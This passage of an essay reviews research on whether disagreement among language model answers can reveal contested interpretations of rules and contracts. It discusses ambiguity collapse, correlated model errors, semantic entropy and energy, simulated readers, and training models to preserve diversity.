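Training also doesn't always narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' answers are too varied on some datasets, and that further training could correct both too much and too little variety. Anyone who uses a model as a detector therefore has to test that model.

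### Dominant views and shared errors

A model can also learn a one-sided view from its training text. If nearly everything written about electric scooters calls them vehicles, the original model may answer every time that they are banned, even without any influence from annotators. On the misconception questions, every model that Karouzos and colleagues tested was less accurate when they took the majority of 16 answers than when they took a single answer, because the models converged on the misconception.

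Later training can strengthen the dominant view. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites research that found annotators tend to prefer answers that were already likely under the original model, even among equally correct ones. Preference data can also introduce new patterns. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), which is about fiction, cites a study that traced recurring names, settings and professions in models' stories to preference data rather than the original training text.

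Contracts provide a clearer example of models following convention. Arbel and Hoffman's *Generative Gap Filling* tested models on hidden terms from 119 recent contracts. The models chose the right version of a term 93.6% of the time when it followed the usual legal or market default, but only 59.8% of the time when it did not.

In an earlier test, a contract let a bottle manufacturer charge for unused stock at either the current market price or the cost of materials plus storage. In 84 runs, models correctly answered that the buyer had to pay, and then had to say how much. None of the runs got the amount right, and 81 chose the price stated elsewhere in the contract, so the entropy was only 0.22 bits. People did much better on this question.

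Adding more models offers little protection. On the 119 contracts, the models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.54. By the formula for correlated votes, the panel of six was equivalent to about 1.6 independent models. Some of that correlation must come from clauses that are hard for any reader. But models trained on the same text, or on other models' answers as Olmo 3 was, can also learn the same interpretation of a contested case.

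### Ambiguity collapse

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for when a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the deliberation and argument through which people usually settle meanings. They exclude words that have one clearly correct sense in context. People and institutions also settle ambiguous terms, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models are different because one model answers a vast number of people, who often treat its answer as final and usually have no procedure for appealing it.

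Their definition applies to single answers. If a model bans the scooter in five runs and allows it in the other five, without ever mentioning the rival reading, it collapses the ambiguity in all ten answers. Sampling still reveals the disagreement, so a detector fails only when the model gives the same ruling every time.

One of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' case studies is He and colleagues' work on constitutional rules, which treats disagreement between models as an inconsistency to remove. Gur-Arieh and colleagues see the disagreement as a sign that reasonable people would disagree too. They argue that agreement among all the models might have been worse, because it would have created the illusion that the rule had only one correct reading.

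That is a good reason not to treat unanimity as proof that a rule is clear. But models also agree about the delivery truck, and the argument provides no way to tell the two kinds of agreement apart. The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements of how often models agree on contested terms.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use Judge Newsom's trampoline case as their case study of legal interpretation. Asking a model for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" assumes that there is one correct answer and that the model can supply it. Most critics have disputed that the model can supply it, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues question whether there is one correct answer, since "landscaping" could mean changing how land looks, maintaining its natural features or modifying the environment more generally. They want a judge to compare these meanings and give public reasons for choosing one. Making the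 model more consistent would not meet this objection.

They also describe a content-moderation system that judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy and returns it to human policymakers if the verdicts conflict. The system applies the divergence method in practice, but it would miss a contested post if the model gave the same verdict under every paraphrase.

### Agreement as a strength

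Arbel and Hoffman take a much more favourable view of agreement. Their six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, came from different developers but converged on the same answers and varied less than people did. All six were right about 87 of the 119 contracts. Arbel and Hoffman argue that courts could use such predictions as evidence, and that lawyers can tell when to be sceptical because a model's uncertainty can be measured. In their view, disagreement between models should prompt closer scrutiny, and unanimity should carry substantial weight without being decisive for unconventional terms.

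The task made high agreement likely. Each hidden term had one correct version among four options. If two readers are each right 88% of the time and make independent errors, they agree about 78% of the time. If they are each right 55% of the time, as the lay readers were, they agree about 37% of the time. The models' greater accuracy could therefore explain much of their greater agreement. Arbel and Hoffman also set the temperature to 0 wherever the provider allowed it, which reduces variation between runs of the same model.

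The readers in this experiment disagreed because many of them guessed wrong without seeing the clause that settled the question, so their disagreement wasn't contestation either. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that their method provides little information about terms on which the parties disagreed or would have disagreed. If a contract leaves a question open because the parties never resolved a dispute about it, there is no shared intention to recover.

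The two papers are therefore mostly about different cases. Agreement between models is reassuring when a correct answer exists and the models are good at finding it, but much less so when no correct answer exists. A lawyer looking at a unanimous panel may not know which situation applies, and measured confidence does not always reveal it, as *M&T Farms* showed.

### Why Choi's results look different

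Choi found models unreliable while Arbel and Hoffman found them consistent, partly because their tasks differed. Choi tested models on five scenarios from contested appeals and on questions likely to divide people, such as whether a taco is a sandwich, and neither task involved finding a hidden clause.

The prompts and models differed too. Arbel and Hoffman object that Choi shortened the legal scenarios and didn't let the models reason, whereas their own models received the rest of the contract. Choi's models included GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are older than the models Arbel and Hoffman used. Each of these differences could have made Choi's models agree less, and only an experiment that changed one at a time could show which matters most.

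Arbel and Hoffman also recalculated some of Choi's results. On the questions about ordinary meaning, the typical person's answer was 21 to 23 points from the human average, and the models' answers were 19.7 to 24.1 points away. So the models were about as close to the human average as individual people were. These distances don't show how closely the models agreed with each other, because two models that are both 20 points from the human average could give the same answer or be 40 points apart.

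Their estimates of how often GPT-4.1's verdict changed over 2,000 paraphrases are more useful here:

| Scenarios | Share of paraphrases that changed the verdict |
|---|---|
| Two scenarios | At most 1.8% and 3.0% |
| One scenario | 2–9% |
| Two scenarios | 28–52% and 31–47% |

All five scenarios came from real disputes, but the model's verdict was nearly constant in three of them. A detector with a threshold of 10% of paraphrases changing the verdict would have flagged two of the five. The result also depends on how the verdict is measured. In one scenario, at least 28% of paraphrases changed the verdict when it was measured by word probabilities, but at most 3.5% did when it was measured by the model's stated confidence.

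### Looking beneath the sampled answers

When a model answers without reasoning, word probabilities can separate cases that look identical in ten samples, such as a scooter banned with a probability of 98% and a truck banned with a probability of 99.99%. With a reasoning model, a verdict with a probability of 1.8% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 170 runs.

*Semantic Energy* proposes looking further back, at the raw scores that the network computes before it turns them into probabilities. Probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If "banned" scores 12 and "allowed" scores 5, the probability of "banned" is 99.9%, and it is also 99.9% if the scores are 4 and −3. The method treats the higher scores as a sign that the model's training covered such questions better. For a group of answers with the same meaning, it calculates

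E = −(1/n) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ z(xᵢₜ)

Here z(xᵢₜ) is the raw score of word t in answer i, Tᵢ is the number of words in that answer, and n is the number of samples. The outer sum covers the answers in the group. Lower energy means less uncertainty. A unanimous one-word verdict would have an energy of −12 in the first example and −4 in the second, although its entropy is 0 in both.

The paper tested this on Chinese and English trivia with two open models, Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B. On questions where all the samples agreed, 14% to 44% of the answers were wrong, depending on the model and dataset. Semantic entropy is always 0 on such questions, so its AUROC was 0.5. Semantic energy had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67.

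*The Alignment Tax* (2026) found the same weakness in semantic entropy on the 40% of its questions where all ten samples agreed. The entropy of the individual words, which doesn't require repeated sampling, still gave an AUROC of 0.603 on those questions.

These modest gains are in detecting wrong answers. Detecting contested cases is a different problem, because a contested case may be common in the model's training data. Hart's question about bicycles in the park has appeared in legal writing since 1958, so a model's raw scores for it could be high even though readers still disagree. An unfamiliar kind of delivery truck could get low scores even though the rule clearly covers it. *Semantic Energy* also states that raw scores only approximately indicate certainty, because the training objective does not fix their size.

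### Asking for the other side

Asking the model for the best case on each side is an unreliable way to find a hidden dispute, because a model that follows instructions can argue for almost anything. If a researcher tells it to defend "banned" in half the runs and "allowed" in the other half, and it does, the instructions alone produce an entropy of 1 bit for the scooter, the truck and the sleeping bag.

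The researcher therefore needs another step, in which the model reads both arguments, in each order, and gives its own verdict. It should always allow the sleeping bag, however clever the opposing argument. If its verdict on the scooter changes with the quality of the arguments, the case is more likely to be contested.

A model may also be unable to present the other side. Dierking and colleagues trained models on one side and explicitly told them which value to follow. Before the training, the models could follow either value. As it went on, they increasingly chose the trained side whatever the instruction. In most of these failures, the models also couldn't identify which answer matched the opposing view, so they weren't simply refusing to give it.

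Some versions that no longer chose the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words, although this ability also declined with more training. A written argument is therefore a better test than a forced choice. A little extra training in matching answers to views raised Llama 3.1's ability to follow either side from near zero to over 90%, while its default answers stayed mostly the same. So a model with a firm default can still help find disputes.

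Simulating readers with different outlooks works only if the model can adopt those outlooks accurately. Disagreement among the 30 stakeholders that Dong and colleagues simulated moderately matched human disagreement over speech policies. If a model can't adopt an outlook, all its simulated readers will repeat its default verdict. If it exaggerates one, they will disagree about settled cases. Suppose 3 of 30 simulated readers, each a fierce campaigner against sleeping rough, would ban the sleeping bag. Dong and colleagues' formula then gives a disagreement score of 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36 for a case that no competent reader disputes. Testing the same simulated readers on clear cases would show how much disagreement the simulation itself creates.

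Another option is to use a model with less training. The Olmo 3 versions that skipped the example and preference stages kept most of their diversity, but they solved only 50–61% of grade-school maths problems, compared with 93% for the Think version. Such a model would probably raise many more false alarms.

Developers could also train models to preserve disagreement. Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, which penalises a model when the mix of views in its answers departs from a chosen target. In preliminary tests, it moved the mix closer to the target. But the target applies to answers pooled across many questions, so a model could meet a 50–50 target by banning the scooter every time and allowing the bicycle every time. Repeated sampling would then give a score of 0 for both. A separate target for each question would solve this, but developers would first have to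 know which cases are contested.
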